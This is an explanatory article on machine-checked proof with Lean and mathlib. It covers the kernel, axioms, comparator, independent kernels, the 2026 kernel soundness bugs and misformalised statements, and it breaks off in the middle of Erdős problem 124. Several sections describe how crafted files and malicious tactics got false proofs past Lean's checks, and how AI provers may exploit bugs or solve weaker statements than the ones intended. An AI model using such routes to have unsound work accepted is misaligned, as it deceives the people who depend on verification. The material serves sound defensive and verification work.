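# Machine-checked proofs as quality control in collaborative mathematics with Lean and mathlib

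## Formal proof, Lean and mathlib

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from assumptions everyone accepts. Mathematicians normally trust a proof because other experts in the field have read it and found no gap. A journal's referees read the paper when it is submitted, and later readers who use the result may notice mistakes the referees missed.

Even expert referees cannot always be certain that a proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and said they were 99 per cent sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales announced a project in January 2003 to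 have a computer check the whole argument, and he finished it in August 2014. Sometimes hardly anyone is qualified to referee a proof. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked people who check proofs by computer to verify one of his because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. After half a year they confirmed that the argument held.

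The difficulty is worse when there are many contributors who do not know one another. People who have worked with an author for years have a fair idea of how careful that author is, but they cannot judge each of the hundreds of volunteers in an online project this way. A mistake in one volunteer's lemma (a small theorem used to prove larger ones) passes into everything that others build on it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which researchers cannot check every result they need, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Clumsy writing also used to be a warning sign. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also have been a terrible mathematical writer, but that AI systems have broken that signal.

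A proof assistant gives people a different reason to trust a proof, because a computer program checks every step. People write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language with rules exact enough for the program to decide whether each step follows. Writing mathematics in such a language is called formalisation. Lean is a proof assistant, and mathlib is the library of mathematics that its users have written in it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Simons Foundation that the main reason mathematicians like it is probably that they can work with people they have never met.

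### A theorem in Lean

It helps to know what Lean is not. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, sets it apart from more familiar programs: LaTeX typesets formulas without checking them, Mathematica computes but is no place to build a proof, and Lean is not an AI system, though people can build AI systems on top of it. In Lean a person writes out the mathematics, and three ingredients of it need keeping apart. A definition fixes what a word means. A formal statement is a theorem's claim in Lean, together with the definitions it uses. A proof is the argument that the claim holds. All three appear in this short file, which proves that n + n is even for every natural number n:

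```lean
def IsEven (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, m = k + k

theorem add_self_isEven (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) := by
  unfold IsEven
  exact ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines `IsEven`. `Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Prop` marks `IsEven m` as a proposition, a statement that may be true or false. The expression to the right of `:=` gives its meaning, which is that there exists a natural number k with m = k + k.

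The line that begins with `theorem` contains the formal statement. `add_self_isEven` is only a label that later proofs can use to refer to the result. `(n : Nat)` means that the theorem applies to every natural number n. The next colon introduces the claim that n + n is even, using the definition of "even" from the first line.

The proof starts after the word `by` and consists of two tactics, which are commands that construct parts of a proof. While a person works, the editor displays the current goal, the statement still to be proved. The goal is initially `IsEven (n + n)`. The tactic `unfold IsEven` replaces the name with its definition, so the goal becomes to show that there exists a k with n + n = k + k. The tactic `exact` then supplies a complete argument for that goal. The angle brackets contain the value chosen for k, which is n, and a proof that this value works. That proof is `rfl`,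 short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. It applies because replacing k with n turns the equation into n + n = n + n. If the value given for k were n + 1 instead, Lean would reject the proof and mark the line.

Most tactics do much more than these two. For example, `simp` rewrites an expression using known equations until none of them applies, so the one word `simp` proves 0 + (0 + x) = x. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) reports that by 2020 mathlib's contributors had marked more than 7,000 lemmas for `simp` to use. Tactics are programs and may have bugs, but a faulty tactic cannot by itself get an invalid proof accepted, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every proof that tactics produce.

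A person who has a statement but no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place:

```lean
theorem add_self_isEven (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts a theorem with the placeholder `sorry` in place of its proof, but gives a warning. Other people can then use the theorem while somebody looks for the proof, though every result that depends on a `sorry` counts as unproved until someone supplies the missing proof. *Visored* (2026) describes software that translates mathematics written in a restricted form of English into Lean, with a supporting library of roughly 3,600 theorems and lemmas. For a large fraction of them, the software first wrote the statement with `sorry` as its proof, and AI systems later replaced the placeholder with a proof that Lean accepted.

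To know what the little file establishes, a reader has to read the definition and the statement, because Lean doesn't check whether a definition is sensible. The reader can skip the two lines of tactics, which saves little here but more as proofs get longer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he found the proof with the help of the company's AI model Claude, and that by his account it would be far too long for any human to check in print. A day later the people who run Lean and mathlib declared full confidence in it in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Humans still needed to check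 the statement, but experts in number theory and in Lean had already done so, since it was in mathlib before Alpöge's proof appeared. The statement fits on one line, Xataka notes, and he did not write it.

Formal proofs take a lot of work to write. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, told Spektrum that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days or weeks, even when every concept in it is already available in the computer. Somebody has to formalise any missing concepts first, which is the practical reason for having a shared library. Lean's website compares mathlib to the standard libraries of programming languages, which save each programmer from writing the basic tools again.

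### The shared repository

Mathlib uses methods that programmers developed long ago to let strangers edit shared text. A repository is a folder of files with a record of every change to them. Mathlib's repository is on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories. Someone who wants to add a theorem makes a copy of the repository, called a fork, and writes the theorem there. They then open a pull request, a proposed change that shows every line they would add or delete and lets others comment. Merging a pull request applies its changes to the main copy, which everyone else works from.

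Before anyone merges a proposed change to mathlib, it must pass continuous integration (CI), a set of scripts that automatically build and test each change. A server runs Lean over the library with the new material in place. If a contributor alters a definition in algebra and this breaks a proof in geometry, the build fails, and the contributor learns of the problem before it reaches the main copy. Rothgang cites the programmer Graydon Hoare's "not rocket science rule", which says that a project's main copy should pass all of its tests at all times. According to van Doorn and colleagues, CI also runs linters over all of mathlib for each pull request. Linters are programs that flag valid code that breaks a library's conventions or is likely to cause trouble.

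A person then has to read and approve the change, as mathlib requires for every pull request. The Lean community's retrospective *2021* counts 5,209 additions to the main copy that year. Each corresponds to one merged pull request, which makes about fourteen a day, and the library has grown a great deal since.

### How mathlib grew

De Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for verifying that software works as intended. It was not obvious that it would later become popular with mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of its most prominent mathematical users, said in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022) that he had "no idea why Microsoft wrote Lean in the first place".

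The mathlib repository dates from the summer of 2017, when older proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Mizar already had libraries. *Growing mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) gives three reasons for starting another: documentation that mathematicians could understand, the aim of building a library fit for research mathematics, and the luck of being in the right place at the right time.

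Mathlib's contributors have kept it as one connected library from early on, with no separate packages for algebra, analysis or geometry. Rothgang explains that any part of mathematics may turn out to be useful in combination with any other, which only works if the parts are compatible. If two packages each defined a vector space in their own way, a theorem from one couldn't be used in the other until somebody connected the two definitions. Mathlib treats vector spaces as a special case of modules, with no separate definition, so whatever contributors prove about modules holds for vector spaces with no further work. *TheoremGraph* (2026) indicates how closely connected the library is. It counts 351,397 declarations (named definitions or theorems) in mathlib and more than 9.3 million links from one declaration to another that it depends on, or about 27 links per declaration.

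Mathlib is hard to change because its files depend so heavily on one another. Between 2021 and 2023, the community had to convert all of it to Lean 4, a new version of the language that could not read Lean 3 files. A translation program produced a rough draft of each file, and volunteers corrected its errors, starting with the files on which the others depended. Much of the Lean code from before the conversion no longer runs, though the mathematics in it carried over.

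The community has published counts at several dates:

| Date | Theorems | Definitions | Contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 44,038 | 15,437 | 132 | Lean community |
| End of 2021 | 72,847 | 24,861 | 209 | Lean community |
| October 2025 | 230,000 | 116,000 | 650 | Rothgang |
| August 2026 | 285,000 | 135,000 | 770 | Rothgang |

Mathlib gained some 55,000 theorems in the ten months between the last two rows, more than it contained in total at the end of 2020. These figures are approximate because Lean generates many declarations automatically, and the total depends on how one treats them. This may be why *TheoremGraph* gives a total lower than the sum of the two columns in the last row. Line counts also depend on what is included. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, put the library at 1.9 million lines in August 2025, and van Doorn (2025),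 in *2 million*, a thread on the community's discussion site, announced that it had passed 2 million on 28 October. Someone in the thread ran two line-counting programs and found about 1.25 million lines of actual code, the rest being comments and blanks.

Mathlib stands out for the number of people who work on one connected library, though it is not the largest by lines of code. Baanen and colleagues give 3.7 million lines for Mizar's library and 4.8 million for Isabelle's archive of proofs. About half of the Isabelle archive is about analysing and verifying particular algorithms. Rocq's best-known mathematical library has only 150,000 lines, yet Rocq's users have formalised some very hard theorems, including the four colour theorem.

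### Two questions about a contribution

Each pull request to mathlib raises two questions, whether the proof is valid and whether the result is worth having in this form. Van Doorn and colleagues made this distinction in 2020, when the library had 85 contributors and its maintainers were already at risk of being overwhelmed. They wrote that an outsider's contribution is easy to check for logical consistency, but that it typically takes a person to judge whether it fits the rest of the library, for example whether the right lemmas are marked for `simp`. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, makes a similar distinction for journal papers, which are judged on whether they are correct and whether they are interesting. As an example, he told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, a result nobody will want to publish.

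The answers to the two questions can be far apart, as they were for the Riemann Hypothesis. The first question took a day to answer. The second was still open when the Lean community published its announcement, which ended by looking forward to the work of explaining the proof's new ideas. These were evidently not clear from the 17 million lines of checked code alone.

The proof that n + n is even is correct, but it would also fail on the second question. Mathlib already defines evenness and already has this theorem, for anything that can be added and not just for natural numbers. If a reviewer also accepted `IsEven`, later contributors would have two definitions of evenness, and a lemma about one could not be applied to the other until somebody proved them equivalent.

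## How Lean checks a proof and what has to be trusted

Lean's kernel decides whether a proof is valid. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Anthropic used 13 million lines of Lean to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody will read all those lines to catch a mistake the kernel missed, so it matters how the kernel checks a proof and what could make its result wrong. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book, describes the kernel as a program with just enough machinery to build and check expressions in Lean's logic, and it never handles the text that a person types.

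### From source text to the kernel

A part of Lean called the elaborator first translates the text into Lean's core language, in which every detail is written out. This translation is called elaboration.

People leave out a great deal when they write mathematics, and the elaborator has to fill it in. In the theorem that n + n is even, the + could stand for addition of natural numbers, real numbers or matrices. Since n is a natural number, the elaborator picks the matching addition. It turns the symbol ∃ into an ordinary name, `Exists`, applied to a property of k. It also runs the tactics `unfold` and `exact`, which produce pieces of core language. Apart from a few details, such as the full name of the addition, this is what the kernel receives:

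```lean
theorem add_self_isEven : ∀ n : Nat, IsEven (n + n) :=
  fun n => @Exists.intro Nat (fun k => n + n = k + k) n (@Eq.refl Nat (n + n))
```

The proof is now a single expression, or term, without the two tactics. Every term in Lean has a type. The number 7 has type `Nat`, and a function that doubles natural numbers has type `Nat → Nat`. Lean also treats each proposition as a type, whose terms are the proofs of that proposition. A proof that n + n is even for every n is therefore a function that takes any n and returns a term of type `IsEven (n + n)`. The words `fun n =>` begin such a function. Similarly, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Logicians call this match between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

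To check a proof, the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. Here that takes four steps:

1. `Eq.refl` takes any value and returns a proof that the value equals itself, so `Eq.refl (n + n)` has type `n + n = n + n`.
2. `Exists.intro` needs a property, a value and a proof that the value has the property. The property is "n + n = k + k" and the value is n. Putting n in place of k gives `n + n = n + n`, which is the type from step 1.
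3. The whole expression therefore has type `∃ k, n + n = k + k`.
4. The statement calls for `IsEven (n + n)`. The kernel replaces the name `IsEven` with its definition, gets the type from step 3, and accepts the theorem.

Programmers call this type-checking, and compilers for many ordinary programming languages do a simpler version of it when they reject code that adds a number to text. It is harder in Lean because two types can look different and still be the same, so the kernel has to unfold definitions, substitute values and sometimes carry out long computations to compare them. If the value supplied for k were n + 1, step 2 would require a proof that n + n = (n + 1) + (n + 1), and unfolding cannot turn that into n + n = n + n. In practice the elaborator makes the same comparison and reports the error before the kernel receives anything.

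Once the kernel accepts the theorem, it adds the theorem to the environment, a table that links each name to its definition, theorem or axiom. Later proofs can then use the theorem by name.

### Why nobody has to trust the tactics

The kernel's check does not depend on where a term came from. A tactic like `simp` may have tried hundreds of rewrites to find it, or an AI system may have guessed it. So mathlib can use tactics by many volunteers without anyone proving that those tactics work, though a faulty one may waste the user's time. Researchers call this the de Bruijn criterion, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the proof-checking project Automath in the 1960s.

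The argument has a gap in Lean's case, because a tactic is a program that runs on the user's computer, normally in the same process as the kernel, and can do more than hand over terms. For this reason, the official guide, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest attempt may contain any number of mistakes, in the proof or in the tactics, while a malicious attempt contains code that deliberately misleads the user or exploits a bug. The guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A system that searches hard for anything Lean will accept can come across a bug as easily as a proof, even without any intent to deceive.

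A mathematician working alone mostly needs protection from mistakes. A project that accepts work from strangers needs to think about sabotage as well.

### What has to be trusted

Trusting a proof checked by Lean requires trusting Lean's logic. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a second checker for Lean, describes this logic as a version of the Calculus of Inductive Constructions that closely resembles Rocq's. If the logic allowed a proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof, it would allow a proof of every proposition, because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean cannot rule this out by itself, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The set theory that mathematicians normally take as their foundation has the same limitation, so Lean's users are accepting a familiar kind of risk.

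The kernel's code also has to apply the rules correctly. The official kernel is a C++ program that relies on other software, including GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and the runtime that manages Lean's memory. A mistake in any of these could let a false theorem through even if the logic is sound. For example, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* reports that Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in earlier versions can, in rare cases, make Lean give incorrect results. Official Linux releases had included version 6.1.2 until then.

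Then there are the axioms. The kernel accepts an axiom without proof, and any user can declare one, so a theorem is only as good as the axioms it uses. Lean has three standard ones:

- `propext` asserts that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. It lets people replace one with the other wherever it occurs.
- `Quot.sound` is about quotients, which mathematicians use to treat different objects as the same for some purpose. On a clock, for example, 1 and 13 are the same hour. The axiom asserts that if the chosen relation links two objects, they become equal in the quotient.
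- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has at least one, without describing which element it is. This is a form of the axiom of choice. Together with the other two it implies that every proposition is either true or false.

Few mathematicians would object to these axioms, although some prefer to prove that something exists by constructing it, and so avoid choice. The term for n + n uses none of the three. Lean also translates `sorry` into an axiom, `sorryAx`, which stands in for the missing proof.

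Some proofs also require trusting the compiler. For example, one can prove that a ten-digit number is prime by running a primality test already proved correct. The tactic `decide` runs the test within Lean's logic, which can be very slow. The faster `native_decide` compiles the test to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiler and on any faster versions of functions that a library tells the compiler to use in place of their definitions. If a faster version ever gives a different answer from the definition, someone can prove a false theorem.

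Building a Lean project runs code that comes with it. Build scripts and tactics can do whatever the user's account can do, which may include altering Lean itself. According to the Lean Language Reference, once malicious code has run without protection, no later check on that system can be trusted.

### Printing axioms, replaying proofs and comparator

In everyday work, people rely on the editor, which shows two blue tick marks next to a theorem when Lean has checked it. The ticks mean that the kernel accepted a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms available at that point. A `sorry` in the theorem's own proof prevents the ticks from appearing, but a `sorry` in a lemma it uses does not, so a theorem can look finished while the proof of a lemma in another file is incomplete.

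The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom used by the theorem or by anything it depends on. For a finished proof, the list should contain only the three standard axioms. If `sorryAx` appears, some proof is incomplete. An axiom about the compiler or native evaluation points to `native_decide`, and any other axiom is an assumption that somebody added. The check takes one line however long the proof is, and it is enough for a reader who trusts the project's authors to be honest.

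A dishonest author could use a tactic to write a theorem into Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. Lean saves the results of a build in compiled files so that it doesn't have to check a library again each time somebody imports it. The program lean4checker reads the declarations from these files and sends them through the kernel again, which is called replaying the environment. It can start from nothing or, to save time, assume that certain libraries are correct. It catches simple cheating as well as accidental errors in how Lean passes material to the kernel, for instance when Lean works on several proofs in parallel. The Lean Language Reference recommends running it in CI. But lean4checker uses the same official kernel and assumes that the compiled files are well formed, so a determined attacker could try to get around it with malformed files.

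None of these checks confirms that the theorem says what it was supposed to say. Lean lets people define their own notation, so a submission can display the right statement while its symbols mean something else. In a May post on Zulip, the Lean community's chat site, Rute (2025) proposed an official tool that would test a proof against a reference statement and a list of permitted axioms. He wanted people to treat any false acceptance by the tool as a kernel bug, even if the kernel was not at fault.

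A tool called comparator now does this. Someone trusted first writes the statement in a separate file, called the challenge. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep the submission's code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof to a plain data file. Outside the sandbox, it checks the file's format, replays the proof through the kernel, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge. In the Zulip Chat Archive, a developer answering questions about the verifier before its release said that its design also blocks some attacks that were then only theoretical.

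The submitter therefore cannot choose or change the statement. Users must still trust the sandbox and comparator's own code. They must also trust the challenge's author, since a valid proof of a badly written statement will pass. The guide recommends comparator for high-risk uses such as competitions with large prizes. When the guide gave this advice, comparator ran only the official kernel, so a soundness bug in that kernel could still let a false theorem through.

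### Other kernels

A proof exported as a data file can be checked without the official kernel. Anyone can write their own kernel, a program that reads the file and checks the proof against the rules of Lean's logic. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug or doesn't support something the proof uses, and people can find out which.

The main external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, a different programming language from the official kernel's. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes it as an independent implementation that lets users choose which axioms to allow. Another checker, Lean4Lean, is written in Lean, so people can state and prove theorems about it in Lean. The paper *Lean4Lean* proves that parts of the kernel are correct and reports that the work uncovered a soundness bug, which has since been fixed. The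 checker can verify all of mathlib and ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel in the paper's tests. Even with a complete proof of its correctness, people would still have to trust Lean's logic, because the proof would rely on that logic.

Lean4Lean is also limited as a second check because its developers derived it directly from the C++ kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

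The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that runs proof checkers on the same set of tests. It supplies exported proofs, so a checker's author only has to worry about whether a given file is good or bad (Breitner 2026). By late November 2026 it had 36 entries, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The main tests are 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while nine of the other entries accepted at least one. Lean4Lean also rejected seven valid proofs, which is inconvenient but cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted.

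The arena's estimated processor time for checking its copy of mathlib is 34 minutes with the official kernel, 16 with nanoda and 40 with Lean4Lean. Someone who doubts that mathlib's proofs are valid can therefore recheck them at home in an afternoon, without the maintainers' help. The scores on invalid proofs call for more caution, because people can only add tests for mistakes they have thought of. A perfect score doesn't show how a kernel would handle a new kind of mistake.

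### The soundness bugs of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed a series of soundness bugs, several of them found with AI models. Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. A malicious tactic could use the bug to get a proof of `False` accepted, but only while running in the same process as the kernel, where malicious tactics already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator.

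The next bug was more serious. The official kernel failed to check part of certain complicated data type definitions. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a file, produced with AI assistance and free of `sorry`, that exploited this omission to give an apparent but invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody has proved it.

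De Moura later published a postmortem, much of which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, Breitner reviewed it, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day. De Moura classed the bug as a programming error and found no fault in Lean's logic. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges that an attacker could exploit it even when the user ran comparator. Comparator, which the official guide calls the "gold standard", would therefore have passed a false theorem.

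After this the developers reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes, including the two July fixes and repairs for at least three more soundness bugs. One of these bugs, in the handling of universe levels (the numbering that keeps types of types apart), could also let a false proof pass comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

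Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found using the company's internal models. Fixes first shipped in Lean 4.33.1 on 21 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes all three. In one, the result of comparing two expressions in the kernel could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. In another, the kernel incorrectly determined whether certain malformed expressions were propositions instead of rejecting them. The third was in Lean's runtime, where a counter could overflow and corrupt memory. The developers also added safeguards that fix no known bug. For example, the kernel now rechecks some rules it generates, which it previously treated as correct.

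In September Trail of Bits described a flaw outside the kernel. The compiled version of a string function disagreed with its definition, which allowed a false proof through `native_decide`, but the `#print axioms` list for that proof included an extra axiom. Lean's developers finished fixing the flaw five days after the report.

These bugs give little reason to doubt the theorems already in mathlib. According to the Lean Language Reference, each of Selsam's three bugs needed a deliberately constructed input and could not arise from ordinary source code. The Collatz bug also required unusual code, which sent a definition to the kernel without going through the elaborator, where the error would have been caught. A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing code like that in a pull request about number theory. The danger is greater where people accept files solely because they pass Lean's check.

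### How much a second kernel helps

De Moura had argued for using several kernels in his March 2026 essay *Who Watches the Provers?*. The idea is attractive because a false proof has to get past every kernel a user runs. As a hypothetical example, if two kernels each had a one-in-ten chance of containing an exploitable bug on any given day, and the bugs were independent, both would have one on only one day in a hundred on average.

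The Collatz file passed two kernels, the official one and a week-old version of nanoda. It passed nanoda because of an unrelated bug there, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The file's faulty expression was in a place that the official kernel did not check, and it had a form that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

In the extracts that skybrian quotes, de Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. The up-to-date version of nanoda did reject the file. But the episode weakens the argument for independent kernels in one respect, because it shows that two kernels can fail together without the unlikely coincidence of their authors making the same mistake. Any two bugs may be enough if someone can build a file that exploits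 both.

Bugs in different kernels are also not necessarily found independently. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that his file exploited a nanoda bug from the same month, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. If he is right, people will tend to find bugs in different kernels at around the same time, because they can use the same models on all of them. They can also report and fix the bugs sooner, so users could end up either safer or less safe.

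In August the official kernel and nanoda turned out to share a mistake. The Lean Language Reference reports that nanoda also accepted the false proof based on misjudged propositions. Lean's developers believed that Lean4Lean did not have this bug, even though it descends from the official kernel. The table shows how nanoda and Lean4Lean handled the five flaws that mattered most to people checking untrusted proofs. A dash means the developers reported no result.

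| Flaw in official Lean | First fixed release | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data type (Collatz) | 28 July | did not share it, but an old version accepted the file through another bug | had the same bug |
| Universe levels | 10 August | recommended as protection | – |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones | 21 August | rejected the false proofs | – |
| Misjudged propositions | 21 August | accepted the false proof | probably did not have the bug |
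| Overflowing memory counter | 21 August | unaffected | – |

A user with only Lean4Lean as a second kernel would have had no protection against the Collatz bug, and a user with only nanoda would have accepted the false proof about propositions. As far as these reports show, someone who ran current versions of all three kernels and required them to agree would have rejected all the false proofs. The July and August record therefore supports de Moura's recommendation, but only with more than two kernels, and with less confidence than multiplying the odds would suggest. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In the Lean Language Reference, it promised more testing and more independent checkers.

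A soundness bug in the kernel also does limited lasting damage if somebody finds it, because users can install the repaired version and recheck all their proofs. Any proof that relied on the bug will then fail. Referees who missed an error would have to read the whole paper again.

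## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

A theorem can pass every kernel and still state the wrong thing. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalising it writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the theorem becomes trivial, since any even number n is 1 + (n − 1). Lean's kernel and other kernels will accept the proof, and `#print axioms` will list nothing unusual. Comparator would catch the mistake only if its reference statement did not contain the same one.

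Lean's kernel checks proofs, but it cannot detect a misformalisation, which is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended claim. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out that people still often treat collections of Lean problems as self-verifying because the kernel checks every solution. They ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five such collections, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. Some are false alarms, and others are repeats because the versions overlap, but in 398 cases the checkers certified a fault mechanically, for instance by finding a counterexample to the theorem.

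### How statements go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind runs with outside contributors. Of these, 1,642 are open research problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations in it, which the paper sorts by cause:

| Kind of error | Typical cause | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | a wrong quantifier or connective, or a missing condition | 140 |
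| Semantic | overlooking how Lean's types and operations behave | 103 |
| Implicit convention | a condition that experts take for granted and the source omits | 23 |
| Reporting | a source that repeats an earlier text inaccurately | 15 |
| Syntactic | a misplaced bracket, for example | 9 |
| Mathematical | a real mistake in the source | 1 |

These are only the errors that somebody noticed. False statements are probably over-represented, because a prover can disprove them. A statement that is merely too weak is noticed only when someone compares it with the source.

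Many of the semantic errors arise because every function in Lean is total, meaning that it returns a value for every input of the right type. This convention surprises newcomers. Subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers has to give a natural number, and Lean returns 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0, and so does taking the square root of −1 in the real numbers. The claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is therefore false in Lean, because at n = 0 the left side is 0 + 1, which is 1.

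The convention causes no contradiction, because the theorem that (a / c) · c = a still requires c to be non-zero. It also saves work. For real numbers, (a + b) / c = a / c + b / c holds in Lean for every c, so nobody has to prove that c is non-zero before using it. The drawback is that an expression can change meaning with the type of its numbers. As *Formal Conjectures* notes, 1 / 2 * 2 equals 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, where 1 / 2 rounds down to 0.

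Contradictory hypotheses are more dangerous, since anything follows from them. Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem vacuous (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem applies to nothing and is called vacuously true. The contradiction is usually harder to see. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem about the shortest period of a sequence. The Lean version assumed that no smaller natural number was a period. This could never hold, presumably because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, which makes zero a period. A trivial proof was therefore enough.

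Leaving out a condition can make a statement harder or easier to prove, depending on what the condition restricts. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Dropping the condition that n is greater than 2 extends the claim to 2, which is not the sum of two primes, so the claim becomes false. If the summands don't have to be prime, the claim is trivial, because any two numbers that add up to n will do. Adding a condition on n also makes the conjecture easier. For example, if n must be less than 100, anyone can check every case by hand.

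The order of quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") also matters. For every number there is a larger prime, but there is no prime larger than every number. *Formal Conjectures* had this trouble with Erdős problem 944, which is about whether certain graphs (sets of points with lines between some of them) exist. The Lean version fixed the set of points before the graph, so it required such a graph on every set of points, however small. The corrected version requires only that some set of points has such a graph.

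An error in a definition is harder to spot, because the statement that uses it can look correct. One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1. It required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But x² + 3x + 1 has no x³ term, so in Lean its coefficient of x³ is 0, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the polynomial's highest power.

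Someone looking for a proof has to worry about all these errors. Someone reading a finished proof can ignore errors that make the statement false, because a false statement can't be proved in Lean unless there is a soundness bug. The reader still has to check for errors that make the theorem easier to prove than the intended one.

### Erdős problem 124

The best-documented case of a proof that solved an easier problem than the one intended comes from the questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and that Thomas Bloom, who collects them on a website, worked out the most sensible version of each.

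Problem 124 begins with a choice of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and concerns the numbers that can be written in each base with only the digits 0 and 1. In base 3 these are the sums of distinct powers of 3, such as 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of such numbers, using at most one from each base. It assumes that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

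In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover made by Harmonic, on the Lean statement in *Formal Conjectures*. Aristotle found a proof within hours, according to a comment by Terence Tao in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

The news reached Lean Zulip, the Lean community's chat site, on 30 November in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Kevin Buzzard replied within an hour that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was right before everyone went crazy. He also remarked that the proof was very short. Bloom answered later that day that the proof was correct and that Erdős really had asked this question, but that there were two versions of the problem and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

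The easy version follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Take an endless list of positive whole numbers in increasing order, with repeats allowed, that starts with 1. If no entry exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list. For problem 124 the list consists of all the powers of all the bases, and the check takes three steps:

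1. Pick any entry x and any base d. Let dᵐ be the first power of d that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
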